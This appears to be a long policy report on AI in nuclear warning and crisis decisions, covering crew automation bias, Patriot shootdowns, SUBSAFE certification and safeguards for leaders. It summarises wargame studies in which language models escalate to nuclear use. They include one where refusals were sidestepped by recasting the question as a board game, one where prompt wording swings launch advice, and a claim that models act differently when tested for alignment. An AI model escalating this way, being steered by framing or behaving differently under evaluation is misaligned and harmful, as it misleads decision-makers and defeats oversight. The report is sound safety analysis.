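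| Crew | Real attacks confirmed | False reports accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98% | 40% | 2.3 |
| After training, more suspicious | 85% | 10% | 2.3 |
| After training, better at judging | 97% | 10% | 3.2 |

Both trained crews accept the same share of false reports, but the suspicious crew is no better than before at telling real attacks from false alarms, and it now dismisses 15 per cent of real attacks. A state whose forces can survive a first strike might tolerate that, but it would still be a bad result for the training programme. Commanders who saw crews reject so many correct reports might also decide to automate the crews' job.

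Three false reports are far too few to judge one crew. Ten comparable crews would face 30 in total, enough to test, as described earlier, whether crews accept fewer than 1 in 10. The 30 correct reports they face would allow the same test of how often crews wrongly reject them. The formula fails when a score is perfect, so analysts usually add half an error to each count.

To check whether a better score reflects better judgement, an instructor can also ask the crew after each decision what the sensor images showed, as the Berlin researchers asked their students about the data they had opened. A crew that rejected a false report because "the spots were not moving" has judged the evidence. If the crew can't describe the images, it may have looked at them without taking in what they showed, or it may simply distrust the software.

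How thoroughly crews check routine alerts can also give an early sign that they may miss a wrong one. In the 2008 Berlin experiment, the students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89 per cent of the relevant readings during the earlier, correct diagnoses, compared with 49 per cent for those who missed it. A centre can record such checking at every alert without planting errors. Crews' attitudes are also worth measuring, preferably well before a test, so that questions about trust don't put them on guard. *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment with 2,784 participants, gave some of them a survey on AI a week before the task.

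Nobody knows how often a warning crew would have to repeat the cycle. Among the students who had seen an early failure, none of 22 followed the final wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 2 of 22 did after twenty. The difference could easily be chance, or it could be an early sign that the lesson fades. To find out, a centre could retrain some crews after three months and others after six, then compare how they handle the next surprise error.

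### How far the results apply to real warning crews

Most of these experiments used students with a few hours of practice and little to lose. Military crews train for much longer and know what is at stake. But expertise does not reliably prevent the bias, since the airline pilots made errors and the review found that experts show the bias too. Real danger doesn't remove it either, since trained crews of the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems trusted wrong information in life-and-death situations.

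High stakes could also make crews trust a machine's warning less. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more wary of algorithms as decisions grew more serious. An officer who accepts routine classifications without checking them might examine an attack report with great care, as Petrov did in 1983. Laboratory error rates could therefore overstate how readily a crew would believe a report of a nuclear attack. They are probably a better guide to routine work, such as accepting the software's classification of a faint signal as debris.

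Workload is another difference. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in their review that complacency, meaning poor monitoring, occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. The students had to steer or record readings while they watched for faults. A warning officer may have few distractions on a quiet night, but in a crisis telephones will be ringing and commanders will be asking for answers. Exercises in a calm training room would then overestimate how well crews monitor in a crisis, so graded exercises should include calls, conflicting reports and a deadline.

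The aids in the older experiments gave short instructions or chose from a list of known faults, whereas a language model can write a fluent report on almost any subject. In *Bias in the Loop*, people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse-gas reports and could accept or flag each one. This is similar to an intelligence analyst checking an AI's summary against the documents, but very different from judging a missile alert in three minutes. Armed forces would have to repeat such experiments with their own analysts, tools and deadlines.

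The hardest difference to overcome is how rarely the event occurs. Almost no officer will ever see a convincing false report of a nuclear attack outside an exercise, so crews will learn nearly everything they know about such reports from exercises. If the designers plant only sunlit clouds and faulty chips, crews will become good at recognising only those. The Berlin students' experience with one type of failure did not carry over to another, and an AI could fail in a way that nobody has thought to plant. Designers can test for this by keeping some types of error out of the practice sessions and using them only in the graded exercise. If crews catch the familiar errors but accept the new ones, they have memorised a list of faults and will still depend on the software when something unfamiliar happens.

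## Organising units so that doubts are voiced and faults are found

An officer who has learned to recognise a false report can stop it only if the unit acts on the officer's judgement. Someone then has to find out why the software was wrong, or the next shift may face the same error. The Army's Patriot missile batteries and the Navy's Aegis warships can both fire automatically, so they are the usual examples of how differently units handle automation. The Navy's submarine safety programme shows how an organisation can look for faults before an accident.

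### Patriot in 2003

Patriot fires in automatic mode unless an operator stops it, whereas in semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise the shot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s missile defence system built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where it can more easily mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told operators not to use automatic mode.

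In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for semi-automatic control of Patriot. Soldiers reported near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down, and after the war the Army came to trust the automatic mode. It then cut the crews' training and assigned less experienced people to them. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had studied Patriot since the 1970s, argued for caution and wrote a paper on the dangers in 1992, but this had no effect.

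In 2003, two of the 11 engagements Hawley counts hit friendly aircraft. In the first, the system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. Commanders then wanted a second look before any further shot, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. When radar interference produced a false missile track, a battalion officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and destroyed a nearby US Navy F-18.

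The Army's board of inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills". It also recommended a reprimand for the officer, because he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight. The crews had trusted the system without question, as the Army had taught them to do.

The Army has since added checks before firing and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But training is not much longer, and soldiers still change jobs before they become proficient. Hawley reports that similar errors continue to occur in the Army's tests of software upgrades, especially when a test departs from the script.

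### What the Aegis comparison can prove

Paul Scharre writes that Aegis crews respected their system's automation and accepted that it had uses, but made the decisions themselves. If he is right, two services with comparable technology taught their crews opposite attitudes, and only the crews taught to trust the machine shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

This does not prove that the attitude made the difference. Patriot crews were defending against ballistic missiles with many friendly aircraft in the sky, and no Aegis crew faced the same conditions. Two shootdowns are also a very small sample. The *Vincennes*, which shot down the Iranian airliner, was an Aegis ship, so neither Aegis nor the Navy guarantees against such errors. The sources are not neutral either, since Hawley had spent years warning the Army and Scharre wrote the preface to Hawley's report.

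Patriot's history is better evidence, because the automatic mode existed from the start and the Army's instructions for using it changed. A member of the investigating team told Hawley that his 1992 paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. The Army could have known about the problem for 11 years, but nobody had to respond to the warning.

### How SUBSAFE works

The submarine USS *Thresher* sank on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that a shipyard had earlier tested 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent of those were substandard, which suggested that the submarine had more than 400 bad joints. The exact cause of the sinking is unknown, but the Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded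 the engine room.

The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months later. The programme covers only the parts that keep water out and those that let a flooded submarine recover. Before a submarine can operate without restrictions, the Navy has to certify its design, materials, construction and testing. Workers sign a record of each job, and the Navy will not certify the submarine without those records, however good the work was.

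Three offices share control. A programme manager handles cost and schedule, a separate technical authority sets the requirements and approves any exceptions, and a safety office carries out audits. Each can stop a certification until its concern is resolved. NASA studied the programme, and its *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) lists the rarity of exceptions and the independent checks among the programme's main strengths.

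Audits cover both individual submarines and the organisations that work on them. The Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026) describes a 2023 assessment that rated the SUBSAFE programme aboard USS *New Hampshire* below standard and found six deficiencies. The crew had to find the root cause of each one and report their fixes, within 15 days for the two most urgent and 60 days for the rest. They met both deadlines. Audits of the programme office in 2024 and 2025 led to 15 recommendations, 14 of which the Navy had closed by April 2026. The evaluation covered three submarines and relied largely on documents. It is good evidence that the Navy finds faults and follows them up, but it did not test whether this prevents sinkings.

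The US Navy's record of submarine losses suggests that its safety programme, SUBSAFE, works. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about 13 more by 2003. It lost one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Such a large drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, but SUBSAFE may not be the only cause. Submarines changed enormously over the 48 years used to calculate the earlier rate, and Sullivan, whose command ran the programme, did not try to separate its effect from that of better designs.

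### Applying SUBSAFE to software that changes

The Navy already certifies some computerised equipment in a similar way. *Submarine certification everyone's job* (EB Landing, 2020), a page for a submarine builder's employees, lists fly-by-wire steering as a special programme alongside SUBSAFE. Software that engineers retrain is harder to certify.

| SUBSAFE practice | Equivalent for warning software | How well it carries over |
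|---|---|---|
| A boundary around the critical parts | A list of every model, data source and display that can affect an attack report | Well, if the list includes suppliers outside the warning centre |
| A separate technical authority | An office that sets the requirements and has no deadline to meet | Almost unchanged |
| Signed records of all work | Records of the training data, software version, tests and approvals | Partly, because they show how a model was built but not how it will behave |
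| Control of any work inside the boundary | New tests and approval after every update | Only if the tests cover the whole model |
| Regular inspections for wear | Regular tests on recent sensor data | Partly, because accuracy can fall without any change in the software |

The fourth row is the hardest to put into practice. When a shipyard replaces a valve, inspectors know which part to examine, but retraining can change numbers throughout a model. An update meant to improve the tracking of hypersonic missiles could make the software worse at recognising sunlit cloud. Engineers should therefore retest everything, including cases the update was not meant to affect.

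An update with a higher overall score can still make errors that crews have never seen. Suppose the old version gets 20 of 10,000 recorded events wrong and the new one gets only 10 wrong, but eight of those are events that the old version classified correctly. Testers should investigate each of these eight new errors, and crews should practise with them before the update goes into service.

Each software update also adds risk. If, for illustration, each has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault that testers miss, 12 updates a year carry an 11 per cent chance of at least one such fault, compared with 2 per cent for two updates. Combining changes into fewer updates may reduce the risk by less than this suggests, since each update would be larger and harder to test. But the software should at least stay fixed between certifications and never learn from live data during a shift.

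Certification should also begin early. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems that operators cannot solve, and that the military should certify systems before it awards a contract. Hawley saw serious testing of Patriot come so late that there was rarely time or money for a redesign.

### Procedures for a warning unit

A warning centre needs clear rules on who can call an alarm false. Any officer on shift should be able to mark an attack report as disputed, and the officer in charge should be able to declare it false. Either judgement should go at once to every command post that received the report. The report should stay visible, because either officer could be mistaken.

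Ending an alarm must not trigger other actions. The conference of June 1980 triggered the takeoff of a command aircraft, and the order to make Patriot launchers ready had a similar hidden effect. Planners should review every order that crews might give during an alarm and check what it triggers automatically.

Officers who dispute a report after making the required checks also need the protection from penalties set out earlier for human-control rules. An office outside the unit should enforce this protection, since a poor posting can punish someone without a formal reprimand. Doubts that officers attach to a report should also reach the top unedited. The U.S. Code already has such a rule for nuclear warheads. The secretaries of defense and energy must send certain expert assessments to the president "without change", though they may add comments. None of this helps if the AI reports a false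 attack that convinces everyone on the shift. Petrov doubted the warning in 1983 partly because the reported attack looked too small.

The centre should record near misses even when nothing came of them, such as a false attack report that an officer caught, a real launch that the software missed, or an order that someone misunderstood. Patriot's close calls in 1991 survived mainly as anecdotes. Someone must also be obliged to respond to reports, as the Army's treatment of Hawley's paper shows. SUBSAFE's deadlines of 15 and 60 days would be a reasonable start. Commanders should not rank units by their number of reports, because the units with the fewest might be hiding near misses.

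Outside teams should look for errors that have not happened yet. They could feed false sensor data to a separate copy of the system, tamper with its training examples or plant a misleading intelligence report. Depp and Scharre raise the possibility of having two separately trained models check each other. If that safeguard is used, a team could search for one input that fools both. These teams should not report to the office that bought the software. The law on warheads, reproduced by Counsel Stack, provides a precedent by allowing "dual validation teams" to give the weapons laboratories independent evaluations.

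Finally, the crew needs a way to work without the AI. The Patriot commanders' improvised solution in 2003 failed because it added a step but left automatic mode on. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without specific permission, which Hawley says effectively took Patriot out of the fight. A warning centre cannot stop watching for missiles, so it needs a usable fallback, with direct sensor feeds, conventional software and enough people who regularly practise with them. The shift commander should be able to switch to it without asking permission, and should have to do so if the AI fails a routine test or contradicts an independent sensor. Of these procedures, the fallback protects best against a wrong AI, but only once a person notices a problem or a test reveals one.

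### Failsafe reviews

Units cannot find faults in parts of the system that they never see. A failsafe review independently examines a whole nuclear command system to strengthen its protection against unauthorised or mistaken use. In the early 1990s, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to lead one. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* reports that her review identified important improvements that the government later made, and that nobody repeated the exercise for three decades.

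In the defence act for fiscal 2022, Congress required an independent committee to conduct a new review of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the system that assesses missile warnings, partly to reduce the danger of false warnings. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that the committee finished in 2024 and briefed Congress. The government does not appear to have published the findings, so it is unclear whether the committee examined AI or whether anyone has acted on its advice. A 2024 review would also predate STRATCOM's statement that AI is now integral to its mission.

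Officials also assess the safety, security and reliability of nuclear command and control every two years, as required by the U.S. Code's *Biennial assessment and report on the delivery platforms for nuclear weapons*. These assessments are more frequent than failsafe reviews but may be less independent.

Outside the United States, public activity has mostly been discussion. Since 2023, NTI and its partners have held workshops with officials and experts from Britain, China, France, India and Pakistan. None of these countries has publicly reported completing a comparable review. The reading list in *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, from the Asia-Pacific research network APLN, includes a 2026 commentary that presents the reviews as a confidence-building measure. A secret review could still remove a dangerous fault, but the state's rivals would have no way of knowing.

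### Secrecy, complexity and complacency

Secrecy makes it harder to learn from errors, because a detailed report of how a warning system failed could show an adversary how to make it fail again. But American submarines are also highly secret, and the Department of War Inspector General still published the number of deficiencies and the deadlines for fixing them. A warning command could do the same and share the technical details only with cleared crews and investigators. The public would then know whether the command was fixing faults, though not how serious they were.

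Extra checks can also cause accidents, as normal accident theory predicts. The Patriot standby arrangement was meant as a safeguard, but it contributed to the second shootdown. This is a good reason to test each new check with the crews who will use it, and to prefer simple checks. A rule that lets an officer mark a report as disputed adds much less complexity than a second AI that supervises the first.

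A good safety record can weaken the programme that produced it. When the Navy reviewed its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, in the mid-1980s, two decades after the *Thresher* sank, it found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy had already created an independent safety office, and it now holds annual training in which staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. A warning centre could similarly replay the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and its own near misses, in annual training.

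Such a culture is hard to copy, even for an organisation that has studied it closely. NASA completed its report on the Navy's strengths in December 2002 and lost the space shuttle *Columbia* six weeks later. The American Institute of Physics reported that the accident board then recommended a technical authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Representative Sherwood Boehlert pointed out in *Rep. Boehert Opening Statement at Hearing on NASA's Organizational and Management Challenges* that earlier panels had made similar recommendations.

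## Preparing leaders and their advisers for AI advice in a crisis

Even if a warning centre fixes its faults, the president could misread a crisis. Much of the president's decision depends on questions that sensors can't answer, such as whether an enemy means to attack or will back down. Language models, the software behind chatbots, give fluent answers to such questions. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). But he added that human strategists already get advice from models, which shape their discussions.

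### How AI advice could sway a leader

AI could make a leader too certain of an enemy's intentions. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), experts convened by the research organisation RAND worried that commanders might launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants given wrong information. An AI adviser might also misjudge an enemy when its information is accurate. In one of the simulated crises in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a model playing a national leader was close to victory one turn before a deadline. Because its opponent had not carried out a nuclear threat, the model inferred that the opponent's resolve "may be cracking". The opponent then threatened a nuclear attack on cities and won. A president who relied on such an assessment might keep up the pressure just as the enemy was about to escalate.

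AI could also make leaders believe that one side has a decisive advantage. If software appears to have found nearly all of a rival's mobile missiles, a first strike may look feasible, and a rival who fears one may want to launch sooner. Both can happen even if the software is wrong. RAND (2020) lists AI's perceived potential, whether or not it is real, among the things that deterrence now has to take into account.

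A summary can hide disagreement. Suppose three intelligence agencies think a rival is preparing an attack and two think it is holding an exercise. "Agencies assess that attack preparations are under way" fairly states the majority view, but a president who reads only that has no reason to ask about the exercise. Human staff write such summaries too, but a president can call them and ask who disagreed.

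Finally, a leader who believes that the other side's machines decide in seconds may see deliberation as dangerous. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) used a wargame to study deterrence between automated forces. According to the summary on DefenceTalk, deterrence used to consist largely of people trying to understand other people, and it now also involves machines. For example, a commander may have to guess how a rival's machines will react and how they will interpret a signal meant for a person. The game covered forces in the field, not software that advises a head of government. Wong and colleagues recommended more wargames at the strategic level, and most of the later ones have used language models to play the leader.

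### When models play the leader

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared AI models directly with people in a crisis game. They asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise a US president during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait. Small Chinese militia vessels faced an American carrier group that had a new AI weapon. In the second of the game's two moves, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The teams chose from 21 actions, none of them nuclear. The researchers then used three OpenAI models to simulate teams in the same game, running 80 games for each set-up.

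GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets. Adding the president's instructions to the briefing made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often, even though those instructions ranked protecting American lives first and avoiding escalation third.

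Payne's simulations did include nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Each option had an escalation score that the models could not see.

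### What the 95 per cent counts

Payne's study is best known for the figure of 95 per cent (20 of 21 games), which it uses for two different counts.

| What happened in the game | Share of the 21 games |
|---|---|
| At least one side signalled that it might use nuclear weapons | 100% |
| Both sides did so | 95% |
| Play reached a score of 450 ("limited nuclear use") or higher | 95% |
| Play reached a score of 850 (a threat against cities) or higher | 76% |

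The 95% in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to signalling by both sides. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* uses the other count and reports a detonation in 20 of the 21 games. That may be slightly too many, because two of the options that score above 450 are threats, so a game could pass that mark without anyone firing a weapon. Payne writes that states three times threatened strategic attack before either side had used a weapon. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75 per cent for tactical use, probably the average of the three models' separate rates (86, 79 and 64 per cent).

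The counts also include accidents, in which the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one. This happened to between 5 and 15 per cent of nuclear-level choices. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and accidents escalated GPT-5.2's choices to it twice.

The rules help to explain why the models escalated so much. The side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, both players had been told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". But the rules may not explain everything, because eight of the 30 options were concessions of some kind and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing.

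Deadlines also seemed to make GPT-5.2 more aggressive. Its typical peak score was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline, though Payne cautions that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. If the pattern holds, a model could give a president more aggressive advice simply because an aide had typed that seven minutes were left.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, the nuclear policy researchers Panda and Reddie (2026) object that games between models provide evidence about models, not people. They suspect that the models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with little on how to accept a defeat. States also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. The objection is right about using such games to predict what human leaders would do. It is weaker when the games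 are used to study what advice a leader might receive from a model, because that advice depends on how the model behaves.

### When models give the advice

Two studies from August 2026 asked models for advice on a single decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed state whose opponent could not retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory. Touchent ran each version 30 times. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game, and all nine took part.

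Four models recommended a launch in at least 83 per cent of runs in every version. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so when its side was winning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to wording. When its side was winning, it recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Telling it to write out all its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, while telling it to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, resulted in a rate of 37 per cent. A president who saw only the recommendation would not know that the prompt contained a sentence that could more than double the rate.

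In the other study, models chose nuclear options far less often. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios written by experts, with real countries in the deciding role and no points for winning. Each model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 and 23 per cent of its answers, and most of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also advised no escalation most often (58 per cent).

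The models' inconsistency is the more worrying result for an adviser. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. Seven of the eight models also chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences between countries may be strategically appropriate, and that their design cannot settle this. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, according to the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026).

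### What leaders do with the advice

None of these experiments shows whether a leader would follow a model's advice, and the evidence on that is thin. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that in crisis games held in early 2023, randomly varying what players knew about a rival's use of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. In the game by Lamparth and colleagues, changing the stated accuracy of the AI weapon had no significant effect on the human teams either. Both results slightly ease the fear that believing in a technological advantage will make leaders reckless. But the players were judging AI in someone's arsenal and had no fluent assistant telling them what the enemy was thinking.

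Overconfidence may make political leaders unwilling to defer to a machine, but it can also make them too quick to accept advice that confirms their views. A leader who already believes that the enemy will back down may welcome AI advice that supports this belief and ignore advice that does not. No public experiment seems to have tested how serving or former heads of government respond to wrong AI advice in a simulated nuclear crisis, so the measures below rest mostly on reasoning and on results from other people and settings.

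### A briefing that fits into one minute

In Blair's timeline, the commander of US Strategic Command has about a minute to explain the threat and the options, which is roughly 150 words at a normal speaking pace. A fixed format could ensure that the president hears what is unknown and what came from a machine before any options. Here is an invented example for a false alarm caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds.

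| Part of the briefing | What the briefer says |
|---|---|
| Sensors | "Satellites show five heat sources. Radar should settle it within five minutes." |
| Machine conclusions | "Software classed them as missiles. The duty officer disagrees." |
| Human judgement | "We think an attack this small is unlikely." |
| Dissent | "One officer thinks two of them may be missiles." |
| Most important unknown | "We don't know if the software was tested on cloud like this." |
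| Cost of waiting | "If you wait for radar, you will still have two minutes. The submarines can respond later." |

This takes about half a minute to read aloud, which leaves time for the options. A person should write the line on dissent, using the warning centre's log, because an AI summary might leave the dissent out. If a language model assessed the enemy's intentions, the briefer should also say how often its answer changed when staff repeated the question. Even if the model gave the same answer five times, those answers would still count as one source.

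The format protects against AI errors only if someone lower in the reporting chain has tracked which claims came from software. Briefers could also come to follow it by rote. A standard warning that AI can make mistakes would probably do little, like the constant "Verify" label in Skitka's experiment. The briefer should have to name the one unknown that would most change the advice in this case.

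### An adviser who argues against the warning

Since advisers on the launch call mostly listen, a standing rule could give one of them a minute to argue that the warning is false. This adviser would offer the most plausible innocent explanation and name the evidence that would show whether the warning is real. To make this case, the adviser needs sensor data that AI has not processed.

A president may discount assigned dissent because the adviser was obliged to give it, so it would help to ask the adviser afterward, "Do you believe that yourself?" The role should rotate, or colleagues will learn to ignore the one person who always dissents. If the attack is real, the adviser uses up a minute and might talk the president out of a justified response. A country whose forces can survive a first strike can more easily accept that delay and risk.

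Language models have a poor record of simulating disagreement, so they may be a bad choice for the job of dissenting on a crisis call. When Lamparth and colleagues had models simulate discussions between advisers, the result was a "farcical harmony", and describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. Newer models may argue better, but a model on the call could share the errors of the system that raised the alarm. Panda and Reddie think models could help players in wargames work out what an adversary might do, and staff could use them in the same way in peacetime to collect possible causes of false alarms.

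### Requiring two people to agree

In July 2025, about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met in Chicago and issued a declaration on preventing nuclear war. Truthout (2025) reports that 127 laureates signed it. The Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) called for stronger human control and more time to check information because AI is fallible. Because people are fallible too, it asked every nuclear-armed state to adopt a "two-person rule" ensuring that "at least two individuals are involved" in any decision to use nuclear force. A second laureate declaration, the *Rome Declaration* of July 2026, again calls for longer decision times and a move away from launch on warning.

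Requiring only that a second person be "involved" is too weak, because the American procedure already involves several people, none of whom can stop the president. To prevent a mistaken launch, the rule would have to require the second person's consent. How much that would help depends on how independent that person is. Suppose, as in the invented crisis year used earlier, that a president would launch on half of the false warnings that got through. An equally cautious second person who judged independently would block half of those launches, while one who agreed with the president nine times out of ten would block only a tenth.

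Deference is therefore the most serious problem. A defense secretary whom the president can dismiss may find it hard to refuse, especially when only minutes remain. The vice president would be a better choice because the president cannot dismiss them, though they would not be entirely independent. A second person did not help Skitka's students, even without a difference in rank. Both leaders might also be relying on the same AI summary. The second person should see the evidence from the AI-free channel and give an opinion before hearing the president's.

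The rule also conflicts with the president's sole authority. A president could adopt it by order, but could cancel it just as easily during a crisis. A law would be harder to set aside, though opponents would probably argue that it interferes with the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief.

An attack might kill one of the two people or cut them off. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being reachable in time, the chance of reaching both would be 81 per cent:

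0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

If any one of three people could give the second consent, the chance would return almost to the 90 per cent for the president alone:

0.9 × (1 − 0.1³) ≈ 0.899.

This assumes that no single event would make more than one of them unavailable, so the three would have to work in different places. They would also have to join the call in time, which senior advisers do not always do.

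Most of these difficulties shrink if the rule applies only before a confirmed nuclear explosion, when a false alarm could lead to a launch. After a confirmed explosion, the president or a successor could still order retaliation alone, so an enemy could not prevent it by killing the second person. This narrower rule would give up little except the ability to launch on warning without anyone else's consent.

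### No AI recommendation at the final step

The last measure is to bar software from recommending a response once the president has joined the call. The software could still supply labeled facts and point out contradictions that people can check. The best reason for the ban is that current models are inconsistent. In a crisis, nobody has time to find out whether a recommendation would have changed if the question had been asked in another language, the options had been listed in a different order, or the instructions had been one sentence shorter.

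The ban has a drawback, since some models would have recommended restraint. But a president cannot tell in advance what a model will recommend, and can hear the case for restraint from the adviser assigned to make it. Enforcing the ban is a harder problem, because a general may repeat a recommendation that the planning staff got from a model an hour earlier, or an aide may type a question into a commercial chatbot. The rule should therefore cover everyone on the call and require them to say whether a model influenced their advice. It protects a president from AI recommendations about how to act, but not from false information.

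### Exercises with false AI warnings, and what they can measure

Leaders are unlikely to use any of these procedures well if they first encounter them during a crisis. A reasonable programme would bring the president, the vice president, the defense secretary and their likely stand-ins together for an hour or two several times a year. Some exercises would simulate a real attack, and others a false AI warning, a mistaken claim about the enemy's intentions or a summary that omits a dissenting agency. Language models could help run the exercises because they are good at producing the updates that keep a wargame moving, as Panda and Reddie note.

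Panda and Reddie distinguish games that train people from games that answer a question. For a serving president, the exercise is mainly training, and its most useful product is the discussion afterwards about who believed what and why. Organisers can still record a few simple things:

- whether anyone asked where a claim came from
- how long it took before someone mentioned an innocent explanation
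- whether the dissenting view reached the president
- how likely each participant thought an attack was, before and after hearing the AI's assessment.

The last of these shows most directly how far AI advice sways people. Over many exercises, it can also reveal overconfidence. If a leader is 90 per cent sure of each of 20 judgements, about 18 should be right. A leader who was right on only 12 would have concrete evidence of overconfidence to discuss.

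Testing whether a briefing format or a dissenting adviser works requires many more people, probably former officials and senior officers. Organisers would give every team the same false warning, randomly assign half of the teams to use the measure, and compare how many in each group recommend a launch. With 48 teams, as in the study by Lamparth and colleagues, the test would reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a fall from 60 to 20 per cent in the share of teams recommending a launch. Detecting a fall from 40 to 20 per cent would require about 80 teams in each group.

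No exercise can measure how likely a president is to launch in a real crisis, because participants know that nobody will die and may expect a trick. Comparisons between two procedures are more trustworthy, since the groups using them play under the same artificial conditions. The most basic obstacle may be getting the president to attend. If the president sends a deputy, only the deputy is trained, even though the president is the person most likely to take the call.

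## Agreeing on safeguards with other nuclear-armed states

Only the rival government can answer some of the questions a president should ask. It knows whether a detected rocket launch is a test, and it can find out whether anyone ordered an intrusion into a warning network. Confidence-building measures give rivals a way to share such information. War on the Rocks (2026) classifies the new US–Chinese arrangements on AI as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they restrain neither side's AI and include no verification or enforcement.

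### How a message to a rival could prevent a launch

A confidence-building measure can make an attack seem less likely before a false warning arrives. The table shows how much this matters for the hypothetical sensor from earlier, whose alarm multiplied the odds of a real attack by 9,900.

| Chance of an attack before the alarm | Chance after one alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
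| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |

The alarm is the same in every row, and only the officers' earlier beliefs differ. Measures that keep those beliefs realistic therefore help even when the AI is confidently wrong.

Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the launch area and the area of impact. If software labels a test as an attack, an officer can compare the track with the launch notice, which did not pass through the software. This check works only if the notice reaches the officer, and in 1995 Norway told Russia about a scientific rocket before launching it, but the message did not reach the radar crews.

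A hotline lets each government question the other directly. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculations. In 1987, the two governments agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for routine messages. The centres' role was extended to cyber crises in 2013, and in 2016 President Obama used the centres' link to warn President Putin about election interference.

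This record supports using hotlines in crises that last hours or days, but it gives less reason to expect them to help during a missile alarm. Crews dismissed the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 within minutes by checking other sensors, and a call to Moscow would hardly have been faster. In Blair's timeline, the president has seven minutes to decide, which is very little time to reach a rival and check the reply.

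A denial is also weak evidence, because an attacker would probably deny an attack too. Suppose officers think there is a 50 per cent chance that an intrusion into their network is preparation for a strike. If every innocent government would deny planning a strike and nine out of ten attackers would too, a denial lowers the officers' estimate only to 47 per cent. A reply is much more useful if it includes an action the officers can check. If an innocent government would always stop the intrusion at an announced minute, and only one attacker in 20 would give up its access that way, seeing the intrusion stop on time lowers the estimate to about 5 per cent.

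### The 2024 statement and the UN vote

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This statement, like the narrower national promises, does not cover the warning that leads to the decision.

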